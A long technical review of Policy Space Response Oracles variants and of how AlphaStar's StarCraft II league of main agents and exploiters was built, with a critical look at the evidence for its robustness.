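Pipeline PSRO saves time but doesn't reduce the number of training runs. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) try to reduce the number of games instead. Ordinary PSRO plays a separate set of training games for each player. Their method plays one set, with every player following the current meta-strategy, and uses the records of those games to compute a new response for each player.

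The drawback is that these records cover only situations that the current mixture reaches. A strong reply may depend on moves that nobody in the population makes, and the data then contain no sign of how well it works. Bighashdel and colleagues propose three remedies:

- A conservative version lets a new policy depart from the current mixture only where there are enough data. This protects against bad responses but also rules out many unfamiliar ones.
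- An exploratory version adds deliberate deviations while it collects the games.
- A hybrid version returns to separate training runs at regular intervals.

The comparison in Leduc poker used the lowest NashConv that each version reached in 100 rounds. Ordinary PSRO was accurate but used the most games. Exploration aimed at particular parts of the game gave the best balance between accuracy and number of games, and the hybrids came close to ordinary PSRO's accuracy with far fewer games. These results use each method's best round, which a developer could not identify in a game where NashConv is unknown.

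### Exploitability that rises during training

The double oracle's exploitability can rise between rounds, and *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) points out that the increase has no limit before the algorithm converges. This is a bigger problem for PSRO because developers usually have to stop it before then, so the mixture they end up with can be worse than the one they started with.

*Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a game of three moves, A, B and C. B beats A and wins 1 point, C beats B and wins 2, and all other pairings tie. Both players start with A. The double oracle adds B and then plays it every time, so exploitability rises from 1 to 2, as it did in rock-paper-scissors when scissors earned double.

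Their solution is to choose the mixture with the whole game in view. For each player, they set up a restricted game in which that player may use only strategies from the population but the opponent may use anything. Solving it gives the least exploitable mixture that the population allows. Here that is A two-thirds of the time and B one-third:

| Opponent's reply | Against A (2/3) | Against B (1/3) | Average |
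|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| B | +2/3 | 0 | +2/3 |
| C | 0 | +2/3 | +2/3 |

Exploitability falls from 1 to 2/3 instead of rising to 2. The paper adds the two players' exploitabilities together, so its figures are 2, 4/3 and 4. With exact calculations, exploitability can never rise, because a larger population still allows every earlier mixture.

In the table, B and C are equally good replies, but B is already in the population. If the oracle returned B, the population would not change and exploitability would stay at 2/3. The exact algorithm therefore has to pick a new strategy whenever there is a tie. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult with reinforcement learning and suggest rewarding responses for being different.

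Anytime PSRO approximates the restricted game by training an opponent network and adjusting the mixture at the same time. The opponent learns to beat the mixture, while the mixture shifts towards policies that do well against the opponent. At the end of the round, the opponent joins the population. This version has no guarantee, because the opponent may be far from a best response when the mixture changes.

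In Leduc poker, where the researchers measured exploitability exactly, Anytime PSRO with deep networks did about as well as PSRO, but its exploitability fluctuated much less. In an earlier test with a simpler learner, Anytime PSRO did clearly better than PSRO, though both finished far more exploitable than counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method that works through the game tree, would be. Anytime PSRO also did better in 13-card Goofspiel, a game of simultaneous bidding. The largest difference came in a game where players choose positions on a continuous landscape. PSRO needed about 5 million games to become less exploitable than its random starting point, while Anytime PSRO was less exploitable than that starting point throughout.

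For these last two games, McAleer and colleagues estimated exploitability by training new opponents from scratch, with the same learning settings they had used for the best responses during training. If this kind of learner tends to miss a weakness, it could therefore miss that weakness both during training and in the estimate.

### Working without a payoff table

When each of two players has M policies, the payoff table has M² entries. A round adds one row and one column, which is 2M − 1 new entries. With more players the growth is much faster, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulation-Free PSRO*. If N players each have M policies and every entry takes K games, the latest round requires

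(M^N − (M − 1)^N) × K games.

With K = 1,000, the cost looks like this:

| Players | Policies per player | Games for the latest round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 199,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 3,439,000 |

Liu and colleagues say that training a best response usually takes only about 10,000 games, and conclude that most of PSRO's computation goes into filling in the table. That depends heavily on the game. The original Leduc experiments used up to 250,000 games per round. If each of two players needed that many, filling in the table would take less computation than training until each player had about 250 policies. With four players, or with best responses that are quick to learn, the table takes a much larger share of the computation.

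Anytime PSRO already avoids the table because it adjusts its mixture using the results of its training games. Liu and colleagues add a limit on the number of active policies. With a fixed number of training games, a larger population means fewer games against each opponent, so the estimated scores become less reliable and the new network gets less practice against each.

Once the window is full, every new policy replaces an old one. To choose which, the algorithm builds a payoff table from the training games. The table is rough because the new network was still changing while it played them. The algorithm then sorts the policies into layers by repeatedly finding an equilibrium and setting aside the policies that it uses, and removes the weakest policy from the bottom layer. Simply removing the policy with the lowest average payoff could discard the only one that beats a dominant strategy,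 since that policy might also lose to several weak opponents.

Liu and colleagues report significantly lower exploitability than with existing simulation-free methods. However, the double oracle is certain to finish because its population only grows. If the algorithm discards policies, it may later face a strategy that one of them would have beaten, so cycling becomes possible again.

### Games with many decision points

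Even with exact best responses, PSRO can need a very large population when a game has many separate decisions. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Player 1 chooses one of two tables, and both players then play rock-paper-scissors there. Each of Player 2's plans specifies a move for every table, so there are 9 possible plans. With ten tables there would be 59,049. PSRO had to add all 9 plans in 122 of 150 trials of the two-table game from random starting populations.

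Their extensive-form double oracle, or XDO, mixes moves instead of whole plans. At each decision point, its restricted game allows every move that any policy in the population would make there. Three policies that always play rock, always paper and always scissors are therefore enough, however many tables there are. XDO needs at most as many rounds as the game has decision points, counting the ends of games. The best known limit on PSRO's rounds grows exponentially with that number.

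In Leduc poker, XDO was less exploitable after 7 rounds than PSRO after 150. It reached an exploitability of 0.1 (summed over both players and computed exactly) in less than a twentieth of the rounds PSRO needed. But counting rounds understates XDO's computation, because each of its rounds requires solving a much larger restricted game.

*Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) examines how much computation XDO requires. XDO solves its restricted games to a tolerance that it repeatedly halves. The solver's error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so each halving takes four times as many steps. After ten halvings, a round takes about a million times as long as the first. In the worst case, the total computation grows exponentially with the number of decision points, although the number of rounds does not. After more than a million visits to decision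 points in Sequential Blotto, XDO was still significantly more exploitable than the paper's own method, which adds best responses at fixed intervals.

For larger games, McAleer and colleagues built a neural version of XDO. At every decision point it chooses which saved policy should make the next move. They tested it on a version of Leduc poker with 20 copies of each action, and on a continuous game in which they estimated exploitability by training an attacker. It did better than PSRO in both, but its advantage in poker was smaller than in the exact experiments because much of the training went into solving the restricted game.

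### Choosing additions by their effect on the population

All these methods respond to one mixture per round and accept the resulting strategy. Global PSRO, which Zhang and colleagues presented in May 2026, tries several candidates and compares how much each would reduce population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the population's strategies can achieve.

In each round, Global PSRO takes one mixture from a standard solver and draws several more at random. A single network, which takes the mixture as an additional input, learns a response to each. The algorithm then tries adding each response to the population in turn and estimates the population's exploitability with Anytime PSRO's method. It keeps the response with the lowest estimate and the attacker it trained to make that estimate. A correction raises the estimate for responses that receive little weight in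 their own population, because those estimates can easily be too low.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this method can avoid the worst case in the games they built to defeat ordinary meta-strategy solvers. If the equilibrium uses only one strategy, the upper bound on the expected number of strategies added approaches four as the number of random mixtures grows. The proof requires exact best responses.

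They measured population exploitability exactly in Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, and estimated it in Goofspiel with 5 and with 13 cards. These are the estimates for the 13-card game:

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 38.4 million | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.160 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| PSRO, equilibrium weights | 0.579 | 0.411 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
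| PSRO, uniform weights | 0.500 | 0.369 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| NeuPL, best version | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.169 | 0.132 |

NeuPL stores the whole population in one network, so comparing against it helps test whether sharing a network explains the result. NeuPL led at the start but finished with almost three times Global PSRO's exploitability. Global PSRO surpassed ordinary PSRO's final result with only a quarter of the training steps. Of the changes Zhang and colleagues tested, removing the random mixtures and choosing among the candidates at random reduced performance the most.

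Anytime PSRO's early lead over ordinary PSRO disappeared by the end of these runs, partly because population exploitability is measured using each population's best mixture. Anytime PSRO's main advantage is that it searches for that mixture during training. A developer using one of the other methods would still have to find it, and Zhang and colleagues did not count the games used for evaluation in the training budget. Their estimates of exploitability in Goofspiel can also be too low if the attacker is weak, or too high if the mixture is poorly chosen.

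### Best responses written as programs

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li et al., 2026) replaces reinforcement learning with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model receives the rules of the game and either the code of the current opponents or a summary of how they play, and writes a best response as a readable program. In the simplest version, that program goes straight into the population. In another, the program is tested against the current mixture, and the model revises it up to ten times if it loses. The most elaborate version uses AlphaEvolve, which generates many variants of a program and develops those that score best.

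Hennes and colleagues tested the method on matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors. They ran it for 20 rounds and then played the resulting mixture against 43 hand-written programs, most of which have patterns that an opponent can exploit. They called the worst loss to any of these programs "within population exploitability":

| Method | Average score | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Programs developed by AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
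| Programs with revisions, given opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 |
| Q-learning | −0.5 | 8.6 |

The last two rows are learning methods from an earlier study. Both had smaller worst losses than the written programs, although AlphaEvolve's result varied so much between its five runs (a spread of 20.3) that the gap to contextual regret minimisation is unclear. After 20 rounds of learned best responses, PSRO with neural networks produced a mixture that lost by 423 points to one of these programs, whereas choosing each throw at random would break even on average against any opponent.

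The worst loss to 43 fixed programs is also a weak test of exploitability. Nobody trained a new opponent against the finished mixture, and the language model may have known the older competition programs from its training data. Readable code makes a policy easier to inspect but can also help an attacker. If a program chooses its throws without randomness, anyone who has the code can predict every throw and win all 1,000.

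## How AlphaStar's league was built

Ordinary PSRO trains one set of best responses at a time, whereas AlphaStar trained twelve agents at the same time. Three were main agents, which DeepMind intended to use, and the other nine were exploiters. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) set out the rules for each kind of agent in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

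### StarCraft II and the human replays

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. Players start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, build armies, research technology and send out scouts, and a player with no buildings left loses. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, with around 10^26 possible choices at each step. Players see only the enemy units that their own units can see. Strategies beat each other in cycles, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

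Learning all this from wins and losses alone is nearly impossible. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that fights well with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it will do worse because it hasn't yet learned to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of well-chosen steps needed before aircraft become worthwhile.

DeepMind first trained a network for each race to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% and then 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. All twelve agents started as copies of these networks.

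Reinforcement learning can quickly reduce the variety of strategies an agent learns by imitation. DeepMind's 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* explains that some strategies are easier to improve than others. An agent that concentrates on those gets less practice at the rest, which then look even worse. AlphaStar's training therefore penalised each agent for departing from the network trained on human games. The penalty depended on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

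The main agents also practised particular human strategies. In some games, the agent received a summary of how a person had played, called z. It listed the first 20 buildings and units in order, and everything else the person had built or researched. The agent could earn extra rewards for matching z, and each type of extra reward was active 25% of the time. In other games the agent chose its own strategy, as it did after training. The exploiters always trained without z. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) note this in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* and propose exploiters that do use z.

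Starting from human play probably affects which weaknesses the league finds. Exploiters begin with strategies that people use, and the penalty discourages them from straying far from those strategies. This helps them find complicated attacks, and it suits a program that will play against people. But they would find it much harder to discover a winning strategy as strange as the robot blocker's, which was to lie on the floor.

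### The training loop

The league consists of the twelve learning agents and a growing population of frozen copies. Each race has one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. A central program, the coordinator, keeps a table of estimated win rates. Every learning agent repeats the same loop:

1. The coordinator draws an opponent according to the agent's own rules.
2. The two play a full game, and the agent updates its network from the result.
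3. The coordinator updates its table of win rates.
4. If the agent has met its condition for saving, a frozen copy joins the population. Depending on its type, the agent then either continues training or resets to the human-trained network.

The three types differ as follows:

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | 35% self-play; 50% PFSP against all saved players; 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or saved versions of them if these are too strong | PFSP against all saved players |
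| Saved | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Reset | Never | After every save | With 25% probability after each save |

In AlphaStar, self-play means games between the latest main agents of all three races, so the Protoss agent also plays the current Terran and Zerg agents. These games keep learning fast. Each main agent plays 50% of its games under prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which keeps matching it against the whole population, but more often against opponents that beat it.

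In the remaining 15% of games, the main agent plays earlier main agents that it can no longer beat, which is a sign of forgetting, and past main exploiters that still beat it. If there are no such opponents, these games go to self-play, which then makes up half the total. An open-source reconstruction, DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, checks for strong exploiters first and the earlier main agents second.

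A newly reset main exploiter may lose nearly every game to the current main agents and learn little, so it can also practise against older, weaker saved versions of them. According to the paper, an exploiter plays saved versions half of the time "and if" its chance of winning is below 20%. This could mean either half of all games plus every game while the exploiter is weak, or only half of the games while it is weak. In DI-engine's simpler rule, the exploiter plays the current main agent if its win rate is above a set minimum and a saved version otherwise.

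In *TStarBot-X*, a later StarCraft project, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) converted AlphaStar's step counts into time. They estimate that each main agent added a copy of itself to the population about every 12 hours and that main exploiters reset about once a day. League exploiters reset about every two days on average, because every 12 hours they had a one-in-four chance of resetting. These estimates assume that exploiters usually ran until the time limit. An exploiter that reached a 70% win rate sooner would join the population earlier.

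The coordinator arranges each game for one agent, and only that agent learns from it. When a main exploiter plays the current main agent, only the exploiter's network changes. The main agent can learn from an exploiter only after a frozen copy of that exploiter has joined the population. This delays the correction of the main agent's weaknesses but prevents weak exploiters from taking up the main agent's training time.

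In the forum post *Setting `policies_to_train` on a per-episode granularity*, a developer rebuilding the league for a different game describes what can happen without this separation. Both sides initially learned from every game. As the exploiter fell behind, the main agent adopted poor strategies that beat the weak exploiter but left it vulnerable to stronger opponents. The developer says results improved after blocking those updates, but this is a single informal report.

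### How PFSP chooses opponents

Fictitious self-play draws uniformly from all past versions, so it spends many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. PFSP uses the agent's win rates to choose more useful ones. The probability that agent A plays saved opponent B is

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C), summed over all candidates C,

where x_B is A's win rate against B. The default weighting is

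f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p,

which favours opponents that beat the agent and gives no games to one that it always defeats. The exponent p controls how strongly the choice concentrates on the hardest opponents. Vinyals and colleagues require only that it be positive, and DI-engine sets it to 2.

The alternative is

f_var(x) = x(1 − x),

which favours opponents of about the same strength as the agent. It is the variance of a win-or-loss result, so it is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. Main exploiters use it when they practise against saved versions, and so do main agents that are struggling. An opponent that wins every game would get the maximum weight under f_hard, although constant defeat teaches the agent very little. Under f_var it gets none.

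Suppose there are three saved opponents and the agent's win rates against them are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The weightings divide the games as follows:

| Weighting | Opponent beaten 90% of the time | Beaten 50% | Beaten 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (FSP) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − x)^(1/2) | 16% | 37% | 47% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| (1 − x)⁶ | Under 0.1% | 6% | 94% |
| x(1 − x) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

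With the square, for example, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. Dividing each by their total, 0.90, gives 1%, 28% and 71%.

Later projects have used very different exponents. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, uses an exponent of 1/2 with a pool of one agent's past versions and no exploiters. *Strategy Masking* (2025) uses 6 in a small league for the card game Coup.

### Why the weighting approximates the worst case

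Vinyals and colleagues describe f_hard as a smooth approximation to maximising the agent's worst result. Some calculus shows why. If the agent learns in small steps and opponent i appears with weight (1 − x_i)^p, training pushes down the total

Σ (1 − x_i)^(p+1).

Each 1 − x_i is the agent's loss rate against one saved opponent, counting a draw as half a loss. With p = 0 the total is the sum of the loss rates, so training improves the average result, as in fictitious self-play. With p = 2 the loss rates are cubed, so a loss rate of 0.8 counts 64 times as much as one of 0.2. As p grows, the largest loss rate dominates the total and training approaches worst-case optimisation.

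Rock-paper-scissors shows how PFSP differs from training against a uniform mixture of opponents. Suppose the population contains three players, one that always chooses rock, one that always chooses paper and one that always chooses scissors. Every strategy breaks even against a uniform mixture of the three, so an agent that always plays rock has no reason to change, although its exploitability is 1. Under PFSP with p = 2, that agent's total is 0.5³ + 1³ + 0³ = 1.125. An agent that plays each move a third of the time has a loss rate of 0.5 against each player, so its total is 0.375, the lowest possible. PFSP therefore pushes a single network towards the equilibrium, provided that the network can randomise and the population contains all three players.

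Training against a uniform mixture of opponents can leave a rare weakness in place. Suppose the population has 100 players, and the agent beats 99 of them 95% of the time but beats the last, an exploiter, only 10% of the time. Its average win rate is 94.15%. If it raised its win rate against the exploiter to 95% but fell to 94% against everyone else, its average would drop to 94.01%, so uniform training would favour keeping the weakness. Under the squared weighting, the same change would cut the weighted sum of its loss rates from 0.74 to 0.02, so training would strongly favour the repair.

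Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) trains an agent for the worst case only among opponents already in the population, so it mainly counters cycling and forgetting. The exploiters have to find the opponents that the population lacks.

### Following one exploit through the league

Suppose all three main agents now rarely build anything that can detect invisible units, because few recent opponents have used such units.

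A main exploiter has just been reset to the network trained on human games. Some human players build invisible units early, so the exploiter occasionally does too. It wins only 5% of its games against the current main agents, so the coordinator matches it with older versions of them, mostly ones it beats about half the time. It wins more often when it builds invisible units, so reinforcement learning makes it build them more often and sooner. Once its win rate against the current main agents rises past 20%, it begins to practise against them directly.

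Once an exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, the system adds a frozen copy of it to the population. An exploiter that reliably beat only the Protoss agent would not meet this condition, so the system would add its copy only when it reached its limit of 4 billion steps, about a day after it started.

The main agents can now meet the exploiter in their own training games. In the previous example's population of 100, a main agent beats the exploiter 10% of the time and every other opponent 95% of the time. With squared weighting, the exploiter appears in 77% of the agent's PFSP games, or 38% of all its games. If the exploiter is the only opponent that qualifies for the separate 15% share, it appears in all of those games too. Over half of the main agent's training games are then against the exploiter, compared with 1% under fictitious self-play.

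The main agent learns to build detectors in time. As its win rate against the exploiter rises, the exploiter's share of the PFSP games shrinks:

| Main agent's win rate against the exploiter | Exploiter's share of PFSP games |
|---|---|
| 10% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 14% |
| 95% | 1% |

The frozen copy stays in the population. If the main agent later forgets how to handle invisible units, its win rate against the copy will fall and the coordinator will again choose the copy more often as its opponent. Some of the main agent's saved versions now build detectors, so future exploiters will practise against those as well.

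Training only against its latest adversary left the robot runner unable to play against a normal blocker. AlphaStar's main agents have some protection against this kind of forgetting because 35% of their games are self-play and their old opponents remain in the population. But a main agent may learn to beat this particular copy of an exploiter without learning to handle invisible units in general. A later exploiter would then have to find the same weakness in a slightly different form. And if the network can't learn the right reply, prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) will keep matching it with the same difficult opponent without solving the problem.

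### Why exploiters reset and can be fragile

Vinyals and colleagues reset exploiters to encourage diversity. Without resets, a main exploiter that had succeeded with invisible units would probably keep refining that attack while the main agents learned to stop it. Resetting returns it to the full range of human strategies, where it may find a different weakness. A frozen copy of the successful version stays in the population.

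Resetting an exploiter makes sense only if it can become competitive again before the next reset. Han and colleagues infer that AlphaStar's exploiters did this within a single training period, because the league exploiters' performance kept improving over the run despite the resets. League exploiters have a harder task than main exploiters because they look for strategies that beat the whole population. They have a 25% chance of being reset after each period, so they get about four periods on average to develop such a strategy.

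An exploiter doesn't need to play well against everyone, because nobody will use it after training. DeepMind compares exploiters to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing flaws. An attack that fails as soon as the enemy scouts it is still useful if the main agent can't yet stop it. Requiring exploiters to be robust would rule out many of the risky strategies that a main agent has to learn to handle. League exploiters don't need to be robust either, so no main exploiters target them.

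Results between saved players show how specialised the exploiters became. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 cycles included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Exploiters were more numerous, but that explains only a small part of the gap. By Han and colleagues' estimates, main agents made up about 29% of saved players, so groups of three with at least one exploiter were roughly 40 times as common as groups without any, while cycles with at least one exploiter were about 15,000 times as common as cycles without any.

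### How the league departs from PSRO

Vinyals and colleagues describe PSRO as related work, and the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts AlphaStar among the algorithms that PSRO inspired. Both methods train new responses to a mixture of saved strategies, but they choose the mixture differently. PSRO usually solves the payoff table for an equilibrium, which depends only on the saved strategies. In the league, each learning agent has its own mixture, which changes with that agent's results.

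In the rock-paper-scissors population, the equilibrium gives each move a third of the games, whichever agent is training. With squared PFSP, an agent that always plays scissors would meet rock 80% of the time, scissors 20% and paper never. If it switched to rock, it would mostly meet paper.

The PFSP and exploiter rules determined which opponents AlphaStar's agents trained against. Vinyals and colleagues also calculated Nash equilibria over the saved players, but they used them to analyse how training had progressed. Some descriptions of AlphaStar miss this distinction. For example, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, incorrectly states that AlphaStar selected its training opponents from a Nash mixture.

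PSRO also trains every new policy as a best response to the current mixture, and normally stops training it once it joins the population. In the league, the main agents train throughout, and only their saved copies are frozen. The exploiters have separate targets and may restart many times. PSRO's output is a mixture of saved policies, whereas AlphaStar's is one network for each race. That network has to contain all the necessary replies, and any randomness in its strategy has to come from its own choice of actions.

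McAleer and colleagues point out that AlphaStar's method, unlike PSRO, has no guarantee of approaching a Nash equilibrium. This difference matters less in practice, because PSRO's guarantee depends on finding good enough best responses, which nobody can verify in a game as large as StarCraft. But the league would lack a guarantee even with perfect exploiters, because its main agents divide their training among self-play, PFSP and the extra 15%, and nobody has proved that this combination converges to an equilibrium.

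## What the league did for AlphaStar's robustness

Nobody has proved that league training converges to an equilibrium, so the evidence for it is empirical. Vinyals and colleagues compared small leagues with and without exploiters, tracked the full league through 44 days of training, and had its main agents play people online. They don't report training a new opponent against a frozen main agent, so they give no measure of approximate exploitability.

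### Small leagues with and without exploiters

The league comparisons used one map and only Protoss-versus-Protoss games, and training stopped after 10^10 steps. Huang and colleagues calculate that a main agent in the full run trained for about 1.9 × 10^11 steps, so these experiments had about 5% as much training. At the full run's speed of 50,000 steps a second, 10^10 steps take a little over two days.

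| League | Main agent's Elo | Relative population performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Each Elo rating comes from 11,000 games against a fixed set of test opponents. The set contained 17 agents that each followed a particular human strategy, and 40 early Protoss agents from the full league, half of them league exploiters. On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0 and StarCraft's built-in "elite" bot is rated 603.

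Together, the two kinds of exploiter raised the main agent's rating by 284 points. The paper gives two formulas for converting ratings into win rates and treats them as nearly equal, but for a 284-point gap one gives 67% and the other 76%. Under either formula, the main agent trained with exploiters would be a clear favourite against the one trained without them.

This is good evidence that exploiters make a main agent stronger early in training. It is weaker evidence about how the agent does against its worst-case opponent, because a rating averages over opponents and none of these had trained to beat the agent tested. Also, about a third of the opponents were league exploiters, which favours a main agent that has practised against such players.

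Vinyals and colleagues present relative population performance as their measure of exploitability. The figures here are win rates between the leagues' equilibrium mixtures, so 50% means an even match. The plot shows one figure for each league, but not which league it was measured against. The rise from 6% to 62% also includes the exploiters' play, so a league with exploiters could score higher even if its main agent were no better. All three leagues presumably began with the same human-trained network and the same penalty for departing from human play, so they likely share weaknesses that this measure doesn't detect.

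Some of the gain may come from more computation. If the limit of 10^10 steps applied to each agent, and the small leagues kept the full league's proportions, the version with both kinds of exploiter used four times as much computation as a main agent alone. Vinyals and colleagues don't report how well a lone main agent would do with that much training.

The experiments were also short. If they kept the full run's time limits, a main exploiter that never reached its target win rate would have completed only two periods of 4 billion steps. The results show what exploiters contribute in the first days of training, when the main agent still has many obvious faults, but not whether they keep helping after several weeks.

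### Forgetting and the choice of opponents

In another set of small experiments, Vinyals and colleagues left out the exploiters and changed only how the main agent chose its opponents. They measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1143 | 69% |
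| PFSP | 1273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1540 | 71% |

With plain self-play, the agent typically lost slightly more than half its games to at least one earlier version of itself. This forgetting is mild, because an agent that cycled fully through rock, paper and scissors would win 0% of its games against some earlier version.

Fictitious self-play almost matched the best result in the last column but finished 376 Elo points below self-play. An agent can do well against its past versions because they were weak, so this column doesn't measure exploitability either. Choosing harder opponents more often (PFSP) raised the rating by 130 points but hardly changed the lowest win rate. Mixing PFSP with self-play kept the fast learning of self-play and removed most of the forgetting without exploiters.

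Human data made a much bigger difference than exploiters did. An agent that learned without any human data reached an Elo of 149, well below the game's "very easy" bot at 418. The network that imitated people reached 936, and reinforcement learning from that starting point raised it only to 1020. Adding the penalty for departing from human play raised the rating by 380 points to 1400, a larger gain than both kinds of exploiter gave combined. Practising particular human strategies then brought it to 1540. Most of AlphaStar's range of strategies came from the human replays, so it is poor evidence that exploiters can supply a wide range by themselves.

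### Results from the full league

For the full run, Vinyals and colleagues set aside the 17 agents that followed human strategies and tested the main agents against them as training went on. They had trained each of these opponents without exploiters, on one hand-picked strategy such as the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds cannons next to the enemy's base in the first minutes. A main agent had beaten a strategy if it won more than 80 of 160 games.

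The share of test agents that the main agents beat rose steadily during training. The plot's caption describes the reverse, the share that beat the main agents, but the axis label and the paper's text make the intended meaning clear.

This is the closest the study comes to testing unfamiliar opponents, and the improvement is evidence of robustness. But the pass mark is low, since a main agent could lose 79 of its 160 games against the cannon rush and still count as having beaten that strategy. The test opponents had also learned their strategies without training against AlphaStar's main agents, whereas an exploiter would have adjusted its attack until it found what worked against them.

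Results within the league also suggest steady progress. Recent main agents consistently beat older main agents and exploiters. When the researchers computed the league's equilibrium at successive points in training, it put most of its weight on recent players. One player, for example, entered the equilibrium on day 20 but had dropped out by day 25 because newer agents had overtaken it. Cycles among main agents were also rare.

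The main agents therefore seem to have avoided the cycling that self-play can cause. That says little about strategies that no league member played.

### Why the exploiters' results declined

The main agents' ratings rose while the main exploiters' ratings fell. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. It could also mean that the exploiters had become too weak by comparison to find the main agents' remaining faults.

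The ratings can't settle this, because they reflect results against the whole league. An exploiter that beats the current main agents but loses to nearly every other agent will have a low rating, even though it has done what it was trained to do. Its win rate against those main agents would be more informative.

The tests against the 17 human strategies support the first explanation. The main agents improved against opponents that had no part in the league, which would be surprising if only the quality of the exploiters had changed. But both explanations could be true, since a main agent can fix many weaknesses and still keep a few that its exploiters no longer have the skill to exploit.

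The exploiters probably had too little training. Every main exploiter restarted from the network trained on human games and had at most 4 billion steps, about 2% of what a main agent had completed by the end. That limit stayed the same as the main agents improved. The adversaries that beat the simulated robots needed less than 3% of their victims' training, but StarCraft takes far longer to learn, and an exploiter has to become a competent player before it can test a subtle weakness.

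In an experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, an agent's success at exploiting fixed opponents depended heavily on its learning algorithm. They trained best responses to a fixed mixture of ten early league exploiters. AlphaStar's complete algorithm uses the opponent's view of the game during training to judge more accurately who is ahead. The response trained this way won 82% of its games, while the one trained without the opponent's view won only 22%. The opponents were the same both times, so an exploiter's failure may reflect how it learned rather than how strong its target is.

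When Huang and colleagues rebuilt the league, they also saw exploiters become less effective late in training. Both explanations are probably partly right. Finding out how much each contributes would take a much longer training run against a frozen final agent. Without that run, the best evidence of what the exploiters missed comes from games against people.

### Games against people

AlphaStar played on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official matchmaking service, which chose the maps and opponents. The agents worked under limits on speed and on how much of the map they could view at once. The final version played 90 games there:

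| Race | Rating | Share of ranked players below it | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 |

On average this put AlphaStar above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, and all three agents were in Grandmaster, the top league. The networks trained on human games had averaged a rating of 3,699, above 84% of players. After 27 days in the league, the agents were in the top 0.5%. The league and its reinforcement learning clearly produced very strong players, but these games don't show how much the exploiters contributed, because no version trained without them played.

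A ladder rating is also an average result against many people, most of whom meet the agent once and don't know what it is. Players became suspicious after about 50 games, when they noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. DeepMind stopped that round of tests and spread the final games over several accounts to keep players from recognizing the agent.

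Testing AlphaStar anonymously was a sensible way to measure its ordinary strength, but it prevented any one person from playing the same agent many times and keeping whatever worked, as an exploiter does in training. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher who reviewed the AlphaStar paper, told Scientific American that he thought the system was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. In DeepMind's own announcement, the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz said he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

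### Known defeats

DeepMind released the replays of all AlphaStar's online games. Huang and colleagues report that in some of them Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. They also say that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, so it often lacked information about what its opponent was preparing. A cannon rush is easy to stop if the defender sees the first buildings go up, but very hard to stop a minute later.

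They don't say how many such games there were, or whether the final version or an earlier one lost them. The final Protoss agent lost only three of its 14 games against other Protoss players, so the number is small for that version. But this is weak evidence that the agent is hard to exploit, because an opponent who finds one opening that works can play it every time.

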